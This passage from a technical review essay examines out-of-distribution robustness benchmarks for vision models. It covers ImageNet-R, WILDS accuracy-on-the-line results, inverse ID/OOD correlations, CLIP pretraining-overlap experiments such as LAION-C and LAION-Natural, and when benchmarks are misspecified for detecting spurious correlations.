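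The four datasets were 1,000 Flickr photos with real blur, street photos of shopfronts, photos of clothes, and ImageNet-R. The shopfront networks were trained on images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and the column below gives their accuracy on images from France. The clothing score is mean average precision over eight shifts, such as a different viewpoint or more of the garment hidden.

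| Network | ImageNet-R | Real blur | Shopfronts in France | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| with AugMix | 41.1 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 57.3 |
| with DeepAugment | 42.2 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 56.3 |
| with both | 46.8 | 48.3 | – | – |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 41.3 | 45.7 | – | 57.1 |

The two augmentations together raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points, while accuracy on ordinary photos of the same classes stayed at about 92%. They added 7 points on photos with real blur, while accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell slightly, so better ID accuracy cannot explain either gain. Augmentation achieved little on the other two datasets. No method helped much with French shopfronts, and most of the improvements on clothes matched improvements in ID performance.

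The two papers agree on more of the evidence than their wording suggests. Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment combined with AugMix and found 10 to 11 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but they found none for DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also found no method that helped on every shift. Techniques developed on synthetic images can therefore help with some natural shifts and fail on others.

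Researchers disagree about how well ImageNet-C scores measure real-world robustness. *The Many Faces of Robustness* calls the benchmark "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", whereas Taori and colleagues deny that an average over many corruptions measures robustness to natural shifts. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the first view. Performance on synthetic blur tracks performance on real blur, and training that distorts textures helps when textures change, but neither result gives much reason to expect a model with a good ImageNet-C score to do well on another country's architecture. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R also depends on which models are included. It was 0.35 over all non-standard models, but 0.76 over models with robustness techniques other than adversarial training.

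They also disagree about whether gains from pretraining count as robustness. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many labelled images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Pretraining on the billion Instagram photos raised a larger network's accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%. Taori and colleagues count such gains as robustness, though they note that the photos may include renditions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* doesn't count them, because Instagram has many drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R may not be a shift at all for that network. Settling this would take experiments that control the pretraining data.

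### Where the line holds in WILDS

Miller and colleagues extended the method beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models. The models included neural networks and older techniques such as random forests and nearest neighbours. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores explained by the line, after a rescaling similar to log-odds.

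| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photos with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW, later years | 0.984 |
| iWildCam2020, new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| iWildCam2020, new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photos with random pixel noise | 0.44 |
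| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.40 |

This "accuracy on the line" is more regular than earlier theory suggests. When two distributions are far apart, the usual bounds allow almost any OOD accuracy. But on CIFAR-10 and FMoW, changing a model's size, settings, training time or number of training images mostly moved it along the same line.

FMoW is the clearest case in WILDS of a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. The trend holds for both average and worst-region accuracy, and networks pretrained on ImageNet fall on the same line as those trained from scratch. CLIP with a new final layer is also close to the line. This fits the more recent scores, where higher ID accuracy could explain all of fine-tuned CLIP's improvement on later images.

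On iWildCam2020, pretrained networks follow a different line from networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that networks learn from ImageNet to recognise animals from many viewpoints, which helps with a new camera but not with satellite images, all taken from overhead. The iWildCam2020 scores are also noisy, because many species have ten or fewer test images.

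On Camelyon17, ID and OOD accuracy don't follow a precise line. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Chance differences between training runs don't explain the spread, since R² was still 0.39 after averaging ten runs of each model. Random colour changes during training raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging. However, all the models trained that way had fairly high ID accuracy, so the pattern might not hold for weaker ones.

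The Camelyon17 test set may be part of the problem, because its patches come from only ten slides and many of them are alike. To test the effect of such similarity, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a small number of originals. R² fell from 0.94 to 0.66 when there were very few originals. Similarity among training images lowered R² much less. The Camelyon17 test set may therefore contain far less information than its size suggests.

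### Models that trade one accuracy for the other

If the line slopes upwards, nobody has to choose between ID and OOD accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have sometimes found only upward-sloping lines because of the models they chose to plot.

Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the final layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. This produced 1,000 classifiers. When they plotted each network's classifiers separately, OOD accuracy usually fell as ID accuracy rose, though ID accuracy covered only a narrow range. To widen the range, they trained sets of 24 classifiers together, penalizing any two that relied on the same features. OOD accuracy then rose with ID accuracy up to a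 point and fell beyond it, so the classifier with the best ID accuracy was not the one that did best at the new hospital.

The decline is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. A large 2022 survey by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern for this dataset and no inverse correlation on any other dataset.

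Teney and colleagues then tried five more datasets and found some trade-off on four. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on Wild-Time's preprint dataset, small on Yearbook, and dependent on the training method on CivilComments. On hospital readmissions, the two scores mostly rose together. The Waterbirds and CivilComments results are the least surprising, since the OOD score there is worst-group accuracy, and a model that relies on the usual background does better on the common groups and worse on the rare ones.

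These results don't contradict the line on FMoW, which Teney and colleagues did not test, and Camelyon17 was already an exception for Miller and colleagues. Teney and colleagues don't claim to know how common inverse correlations are. They also note that the best published methods on Camelyon17 beat all their classifiers on both scores, so the trade-off applies to one type of network and not to the task itself. But a single case is enough to show that a developer can't assume the scores will rise together. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) supports this with theory, showing that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

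Selecting models by training-domain validation tends to discard those that trade some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy, as with IRM on Colored MNIST. If a study keeps only the models with the best ID accuracy, finding no trade-off among them is weak evidence that none exists.

### From ImageNet to real applications

ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 well. To test whether it also predicts how useful a network will be in medicine or ecology, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, evaluated 19 network designs, from AlexNet to networks of 2022, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned each network on each dataset and tuned its settings extensively.

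The table covers the networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. A slope of 0.11 means that ten more points on ImageNet came with about one more point on the new task.

| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images of cells | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
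| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Networks still had room to improve on the eye disease task, so the flat slope there can't be explained by every decent network having reached the ceiling. The winning entry in the original competition scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians. With more data, larger images and stronger augmentation, Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from a ResNet-50 and 0.890 from the deeper ResNet-152. Extra augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03, but using a better ImageNet network didn't help.

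These experiments measure transfer, not OOD accuracy. Each network learned from labelled examples of the new task, and its test images came from the same source as those examples. Even the camera-trap test used only cameras that appeared in the training data. Fang and colleagues contrast their result with that of Miller and colleagues, in which ID and OOD accuracy refer to the same task. The two findings are compatible, but together they limit what a hospital can conclude from a strong linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy on an ImageNet benchmark, which shows only that accuracy on one set of web photos predicts accuracy on another.

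### Whether a predictable test is worth running

The argument for retiring older benchmarks is that if ID accuracy already predicts the OOD score, running the OOD test on another standard model adds little, and a higher score is not evidence of progress on the shift. This seems right for ranking ordinary ImageNet models on ImageNetV2.

However, a high R² can exaggerate how well the line predicts the order of models with similar accuracy. Suppose a group of models has ID accuracies spread evenly over 27 points, OOD accuracy rises one point for each point of ID accuracy, and the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of half a point. R² is then 0.996, the same as for ImageNetV2. Among models within two points of each other, the same scatter lowers R² to about 0.57. ImageNetV2 is still a poor way to rank these models, because its 10,000 photos are only enough to measure accuracy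 to within about a point, and much of the scatter may be noise. On a larger test set, differences of that size could be real.

Even when the loss of accuracy is predictable, a developer still needs to know how large it will be, and that differs from one shift to another. Working out the slope and height of the line requires OOD data. Once someone has measured them for a benchmark, it makes sense to stop treating each new OOD score as a separate achievement, but researchers still need the test set to find models that deviate from the line. CLIP, used without fine-tuning, was well above the line on all the natural ImageNet shifts that Miller and colleagues tested, which ID accuracy alone would not have shown.

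The case for retirement is much weaker for the parts of WILDS where the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is weak or absent. On Camelyon17, ID accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy at a new hospital for networks trained in the ordinary way. The OOD test is therefore necessary, although it is noisy because it has so few slides.

Whether ID and OOD scores fall on a line can depend on the ID test set. In the first version of iWildCam2020, the WILDS team randomly split photos from the training cameras between training and ID testing. Camera traps take photos in bursts, so some ID test photos were nearly identical to training photos. When Miller and colleagues used that version, the pretrained networks had similarly high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely. The correlation was much clearer in the later version, which separates the photos by date, even though the OOD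 test still measured the same thing. A researcher who had only the first version might have concluded that ID performance could not predict performance on new cameras.

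## Experiments that control what a model saw in pretraining

Miller and colleagues found that CLIP was more accurate on every natural ImageNet shift they tested than expected from its ImageNet accuracy, possibly because it had already seen similar images in pretraining. ImageNet-era benchmarks use blur, noise, sketches and cartoons because ImageNet contains few of them, but they are common on the web. If prior exposure explains CLIP's scores, these benchmarks no longer test OOD generalisation in models trained on web images.

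Pretraining overlap occurs when a model's pretraining data contains material like that in a supposedly OOD test set. A model that has seen a million other cartoons has an advantage on a cartoon test even if every test image is new to it. To measure this effect, researchers need to know what a model was trained on. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so they mostly use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP trained on it.

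### Blur, noise and the design of LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out of distribution for models trained on web images. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression artefacts. The search doesn't show how common such images are or how much they help models on ImageNet-C.

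The LAION-C paper also argues that ImageNet-C is saturating. The average accuracy of the models tested stayed close to 60% or above and declined little as the corruptions became more severe. An accuracy of 60% still leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the better evidence comes from a simplified version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. Scores on that version had levelled off, while the same models' scores on the new benchmark, LAION-C, varied widely.

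One comparison in the LAION-C paper probably exaggerates how much more models' scores vary on LAION-C than on other benchmarks. For nine models pretrained on LAION, the paper reports a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and 10 on other benchmarks. But the overall LAION-C scores of four such models, which it lists separately, have a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The larger figure presumably includes differences between mild and severe distortions. ImageNet-C also remains somewhat useful for telling which models are more robust. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

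LAION-C applies six distortions that Li and colleagues designed to be rare even on the web. They took 273 ImageNet validation photos for each of 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied every distortion at five intensities, for a total of 131,040 images. They set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing, which is about 6% accuracy with 16 classes. Accuracy falls gradually over the lower intensities.

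The LAION-C paper checks that its distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's by comparing each benchmark with LAION using FID, a measure of how far apart two collections of images are in a network's features. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the paper's claim, but it doesn't establish why LAION-C is harder. A distortion can be difficult because it is new or because it destroys most of the information in the photo.

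In a further experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on other ImageNet photos with the same six distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. This shows that distorted photos keep much of the information needed to classify them, and that exposure to a distortion can greatly improve accuracy. Exposure to ordinary blur in web photos is less direct than training on the exact distortions in the test, so it could have a much smaller effect on ImageNet-C scores.

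### People and models on unfamiliar distortions

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. High accuracy earned a small bonus. The practice images used different distortions from the test images, so the students could not prepare for the test distortions. Together they completed 11,400 trials.

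| Distortion | What it does to the photo | Best model | GPT-4o | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with pictures of similar colour | 53.6 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Displaces strips of the image and shifts its colour channels | 78.2 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
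| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other photos | 53.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average of the six | | 67.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

(The 67.5% is the average of the best single model, a version of EVA, a large vision transformer.)

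Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. This is true on average, but the models' lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best people and the best models are about equal, and people are ahead on mosaics. The "best human" figure combines the best human score on each distortion. Each student seems to have seen only two distortions, so each of these scores is the best of about six people, and a larger sample would probably have included someone better.

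The models also succeed differently from people, and their mistakes overlap only modestly with people's. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, so a model that still answers correctly is probably using the background.

The good scores are evidence against the simplest version of the overlap argument, that web-trained models can handle only distortions they have already seen. If that were true, these models should have failed on LAION-C, but the best ones did not. Li and colleagues call this reassuring and interpret it as real progress in handling unexpected inputs. One reservation is that EVA was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, which they suggest may help with stickers and shapes, so a training task may prepare a model for a test even if the training images don't.

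### Removing the images most like the test

To find out how much of a model's score comes from having seen certain images in pretraining, researchers have to train the same model with and without them. Comparing benchmarks cannot show this. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began with training images that closely resemble particular test images. They measured the similarity between a training image and a test image by the angle between their CLIP feature vectors.

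It was reasonable to suspect that CLIP did well on ImageNet-Sketch because it had seen similar images in pretraining. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP also classified up to 69% of sketches correctly when they had a duplicate in LAION, but only 35% when they had no similar counterpart. However, the sketches with no counterpart may also be unusual or badly drawn, so this correlation doesn't show that seeing similar images caused the higher accuracy.

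The researchers therefore made LAION as unlike the test as ImageNet is. For each test image t, they removed every LAION image x with

s(t, x) > max over ImageNet training images z of s(t, z).

The experiment used a deduplicated version of LAION with ImageNet added. For ImageNet-Sketch, the filtering rule removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14%, so near-copies explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

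This is the best evidence that CLIP has not simply memorized the test images. However, the rule removes a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembles a test sketch, and it leaves most sketches of other things in place. The model could still have learned from the remaining sketches what drawn objects look like.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues followed up by removing the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They separated natural images, mostly photos with fine texture, from renditions such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, whose textures are flat or simplified. They put mixtures of the two and unclear cases in a third, ambiguous group.

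One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. The team used 13,000 of them to train classifiers, which then sorted the roughly 200 million images left in LAION after duplicates were removed. To keep the datasets very pure, the team accepted an image only if the classifier's confidence reached a level at which it was right 98% of the time on the validation images. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The team left out nearly two-thirds of the images because they fell below the required confidence.

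The classifiers also showed that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the images left after near-copies were removed in the earlier experiment, which had missed them. The test sets were also impure. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues also made cleaned versions of the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

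| Training data | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| The same, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| The same, with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model scored 40 points on rendition tests when trained on a random sample of LAION, and about 22 points lower when trained without renditions. In-domain examples therefore account for a little over half of CLIP's accuracy on these tests in this experiment. The second row shows more clearly that the renditions caused the difference, since replacing some photos with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images.

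On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the model trained on LAION-Natural had effective robustness much closer to that of ImageNet-trained networks. But on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, it had as much as models trained on all of LAION. Exposure to drawings therefore cannot explain CLIP's advantage on shifts between photos. Exposure to a wide range of photos might, but the experiment doesn't test this because LAION-Natural still contains that range.

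### How good is the filter?

Any filter that sorts millions of images will make mistakes. Any renditions it left in LAION-Natural would have helped the model on the rendition tests, so a perfect filter would probably have produced an even larger drop.

The effect of wrongly rejecting natural images is harder to assess. The filter accepted only 44% of the natural images in the held-out sample, and it may have favoured typical photos over unusual ones that teach a model more about shape. It also excluded ambiguous images, such as photos with large stylised elements. But models trained on LAION-Natural scored slightly better on natural tests than models trained on a random sample, so LAION-Natural doesn't seem to be poor training data in general. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control which objects appear in each dataset, so LAION-Natural may contain fewer examples of some classes.

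It is also uncertain whether the result holds for models trained on billions of images, as many now in use were. On most rendition tests, models trained on natural images were roughly 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on random samples. This ratio stayed about the same for datasets from 4 to 57 million images, which makes it plausible that the result holds for larger ones.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran smaller experiments that controlled classes and styles more tightly. They started from a set of mostly natural images, added images in DomainNet's other styles, and tested CLIP on sketches of a fixed set of classes.

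| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5 |
| Natural images and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The same, but with sketches of classes outside DomainNet instead | 36.9 |
| Natural images, other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Seeing clip art and paintings raised accuracy on sketches by nearly 11 points, although the model had not been deliberately given any sketches. CLIP's performance on drawings is therefore partly real generalisation across styles, not just the result of exposure. Adding sketches of the tested classes raised accuracy by another 14 points. In the third row, sketches of some classes slightly reduced accuracy on the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to classify any sketch as one of the classes it had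 seen as sketches. Using sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test avoided this problem and improved accuracy. Even a varied training set did not help with Quickdraw, DomainNet's collection of very rough drawings.

### Making a model forget

Training the 28 CLIP models in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* from scratch took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, instead tried to make an existing CLIP model forget part of what it had learned. They trained it so that a second network could not distinguish its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

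After the forgetting procedure, accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had only the ordinary training. But average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%, so the procedure removed more than knowledge of DomainNet's styles. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) gives some support to the general approach with a smaller ImageNet test, in which making CLIP forget a subset had a similar effect to training it without that subset. Forgetting is a useful check that takes little compute, but results from filtering the training data are easier to interpret.

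### Splitting DomainBed by what CLIP already recognises

DomainBed's leading methods now start from CLIP, which makes it hard to tell how much their scores owe to the method. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, propose the Alignment Hypothesis: a fine-tuned model will do well on an image if and only if the pretrained model already matched that image well with its correct label. Let f and g be CLIP's image and text encoders before fine-tuning. The alignment score of an image x with label y is then

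A(x, y) = cos(f(x), g("a photo of a y")).

They took five DomainBed datasets, grouped the test images by this score and measured a fine-tuned model's accuracy in each group. Accuracy ranged from almost zero at low scores to nearly perfect at high ones, though many of the lowest-scoring images had wrong labels. Similarity to the nearest image in LAION predicted accuracy much less well, even though they found exact copies of some test images there. Accuracy seemed to depend more on what CLIP had learned about an image than on whether it had seen a similar one.

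Teterwak and colleagues used the alignment score to divide the test images. They dropped images with scores below 0.15, where wrong labels were common, and those with scores above 0.4, which often had the label written in the picture. DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") contains the remaining images with scores above 0.21, and DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining") contains those with scores below it. They chose 0.21 because accuracy began to rise sharply there, and they acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective.

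| Method | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned with data from the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO and CLIPood are designed to keep the fine-tuned network close to the original CLIP. On the IP images, they come within about seven points of a model trained on the test domain, but on the OOP images they fall almost 19 points short. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and do not learn new features that generalise.

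The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Even the model trained on the test domain loses 15 points from IP to OOP, more than half of CLIPood's 28-point loss, so the OOP images are harder for reasons unrelated to a new domain. In most of the datasets, the object tends to be smaller in low-scoring images. Some labels are also still wrong. In samples with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, the share of mislabelled images ranged from none in PACS to 23% in Terra Incognita. CLIPood also gains more over the original CLIP on OOP images (9.0 points) than on IP images (5.7), so fine-tuning seems to teach it something new.

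The average also depends heavily on one dataset, the camera-trap photos in Terra Incognita. On its OOP images, CLIPood scores 19.9%, while a model trained on the test cameras scores 83.2%. On the other four datasets, CLIPood trails the model trained on the test domain by an average of less than eight points on OOP images and less than one on IP images.

The alignment score measures how well CLIP matches an image with its label, not whether CLIP trained on that image or similar ones, so the names of the two parts, such as "in-pretraining", can mislead. CLIP could score well on an entirely new kind of image because it generalises well, and Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about how alignment arises. The split can show where a fine-tuning method helps, but it cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of generalisation.

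### When the reason for robustness matters

Accuracy on cartoons is still worth measuring even if a model learned from other cartoons, since someone who needs to sort cartoons has no reason to mind. Similarly, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests how CLIP and another widely used vision model respond to changes such as JPEG compression. The results are useful to anyone whose images are compressed, even though the web is full of JPEGs.

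The reason for a high score matters more when someone wants to predict how a model will do on inputs that are rare on the web. If a model does well on ImageNet-R because it has seen millions of drawings, its score is weak evidence that it will cope with a new microscope or an unusual camera. The reason also matters when comparing training methods. On the well-aligned part of PACS, CLIP scored 98.5% before fine-tuning and 97.7% after fine-tuning with CLIPood, which corrected 70 of the original model's mistakes but introduced 179 new ones. A researcher who saw only the final score might credit CLIPood for the high accuracy, even though CLIPood had slightly reduced it.

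For these purposes, LAION-C is only a partial replacement for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues made its distortions highly artificial because web training data probably includes every realistic corruption. But few users will need to classify a photo covered with 1,200 small patches of other photos, so the objection that synthetic shifts are unlike deployment applies to LAION-C even more than to ImageNet-C. LAION-C can test whether a model handles unfamiliar distortions, but a developer would still need evidence that this ability carries over to deployment.

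### Retiring a benchmark for one class of model

Whether a test set is OOD depends on what the model was trained on, so a benchmark can become invalid for one class of model and remain valid for another. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are examples. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered ImageNet's training set down to natural images and retrained ResNet-50 networks, they found no significant difference in performance. The two benchmarks therefore still test whether an ImageNet-trained network can generalise from photos to drawings. They also test this in a CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural, but not in one trained on all of LAION.

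The case for retiring ImageNet-C for web-trained models is plausible but less complete. LAION clearly contains similar corruptions, but none of these experiments included a model trained on a version of LAION without them, so they don't show how much of a model's ImageNet-C score depends on having seen such corruptions in pretraining.

Researchers can also retire parts of a collection. The table compares CLIPood's accuracy on five whole DomainBed datasets with the accuracy of a model also trained on data from the test domain.

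| Dataset | CLIPood | Fine-tuned with data from the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| Office-Home | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| VLCS | 83.4 | 87.9 |
| DomainNet | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 58.5 | 92.4 |

PACS and Office-Home are now almost useless for measuring how well models that start from CLIP generalise to a new domain. Terra Incognita is still a demanding test, and the most realistic of the five. This gives some reason to expect that iWildCam2020, the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, will remain useful for CLIP models longer than the benchmarks based on artistic styles. But specialist datasets can also stop being useful tests, as the pathology models' scores on Camelyon17 show.

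If a developer doesn't disclose a model's training data, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a benchmark is still out-of-distribution (OOD) for that model. They can report the model's accuracy on sketches or blurred photos, but they have no good grounds for calling it OOD accuracy. New benchmarks face the same problem once they are public. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, because its scores would then no longer measure how a model handles distortions it has not seen.

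## When a shift can reveal reliance on spurious correlations

Many methods for domain generalisation are meant to stop models relying on spurious correlations. A shift reveals that reliance only if it makes the spurious feature misleading enough to reduce accuracy. Many shifts don't, so a test set can be entirely new to a model and still be the wrong test for these methods.

### Two features and a threshold

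Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no label from two features. The stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature agrees with it 90% of the time in training and a fraction p of the time at test. The two features are independent given the label. When they disagree in training, the spurious feature is right three times as often as the stable one, so a model trained with ERM always predicts the label that the spurious feature indicates. Its ID accuracy is 90% and its OOD accuracy is p. A model that uses only the stable feature scores 75% on both.

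| p | Model using the spurious feature, OOD | Model using the stable feature, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% |

At p = 80%, the first model loses ten points to the shift but still scores higher than the second. A researcher would conclude from this comparison that removing the spurious feature is a mistake. At p = 10%, as in Colored MNIST, the same model fails badly. The ranking flips at p = 75%, the accuracy of the stable feature. At p = 60%, the spurious feature still predicts the label better than chance (50%), but the first model scores 15 points below the second.

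A model can also rely on a spurious feature without losing any accuracy under a shift. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* includes a case in which the stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the spurious one agrees 80% and 75% of the time in two training domains. Because the stable feature is stronger here, ERM always predicts the label it indicates and uses the spurious feature only to set its confidence. If the spurious feature then agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test, accuracy stays at 90%, but ERM's squared error rises from about 0.15 to 0.28. The error of a model that ignores the spurious feature stays at 0.18. A benchmark scored by accuracy would not detect this problem, although it would matter to a doctor who acts on the model's confidence.

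### The conditions

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks resemble the case of p = 80%. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well to the test data, as Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains. In a well-specified benchmark, relying on the spurious correlations makes models generalise worse.

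Stanford HAI's article describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not been treated yet. Testing it at a second hospital might not expose this, because treated patients there have tubes too. Accuracy could fall there because the scanners differ, even if relying on tubes still improved the score.

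Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that out of distribution, either the non-causal correlations must reverse or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. A small calculation shows why either change is enough.

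Let the label Y be +1 or −1. The stable feature has mean Y and standard deviation 1 everywhere. The spurious feature has the same mean and standard deviation in training, but mean mY and standard deviation s at test. Both are normally distributed and, for a given label, independent. They are equally informative in training, so the best model adds them and predicts the sign of the sum. At test, Y times the sum has mean 1 + m and standard deviation √(1 + s²), which gives an accuracy of

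Φ((1 + m)/√(1 + s²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A model that uses only the stable feature has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. The shift therefore reveals the reliance if and only if

(1 + m)/√(1 + s²) < 1.

| Spurious feature at test | m | s | Accuracy using both features | Does the shift reveal the reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | No |
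| Half as strong | 0.5 | 1 | 85.6% | No |
| One-fifth as strong | 0.2 | 1 | 80.2% | Yes |
| As strong, but twice as noisy | 1 | 2 | 81.4% | Yes |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 50.0% | Yes |

In the second row, a method that removed the spurious feature entirely would score worse than ERM. The dataset still looks like a good test of robustness, because the spurious correlation has lost half its strength and accuracy has dropped by more than six points.

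### Why accuracy on the line disappears

In the example with p, imagine a collection of models that follow the spurious feature on a fraction q of inputs and the stable feature on the rest. Their ID accuracy is 75 + 15q and their OOD accuracy is 75 + (p − 75)q, both in per cent. Eliminating q gives

OOD = 75 + ((p − 75)/15)(ID − 75).

At p = 80% the slope is +1/3, so the models show accuracy on the line. At p = 10% the slope is about −4.3. The sign changes at p = 75%, where relying on the spurious feature starts to do harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that under their conditions a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy should not appear. If it does appear across many models, they judge the benchmark misspecified. This test is practical because it doesn't require knowing what the spurious features are.

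Teney and colleagues had already proved a related result for linear regression. Their spurious features are noisy copies of the label, and the amount of noise differs between the ID and OOD data. If it differs enough, giving the model one more spurious feature lowers its ID error and raises its OOD error. (They use "misspecification" for a training objective that conflicts with the goal, not for a flawed benchmark.)

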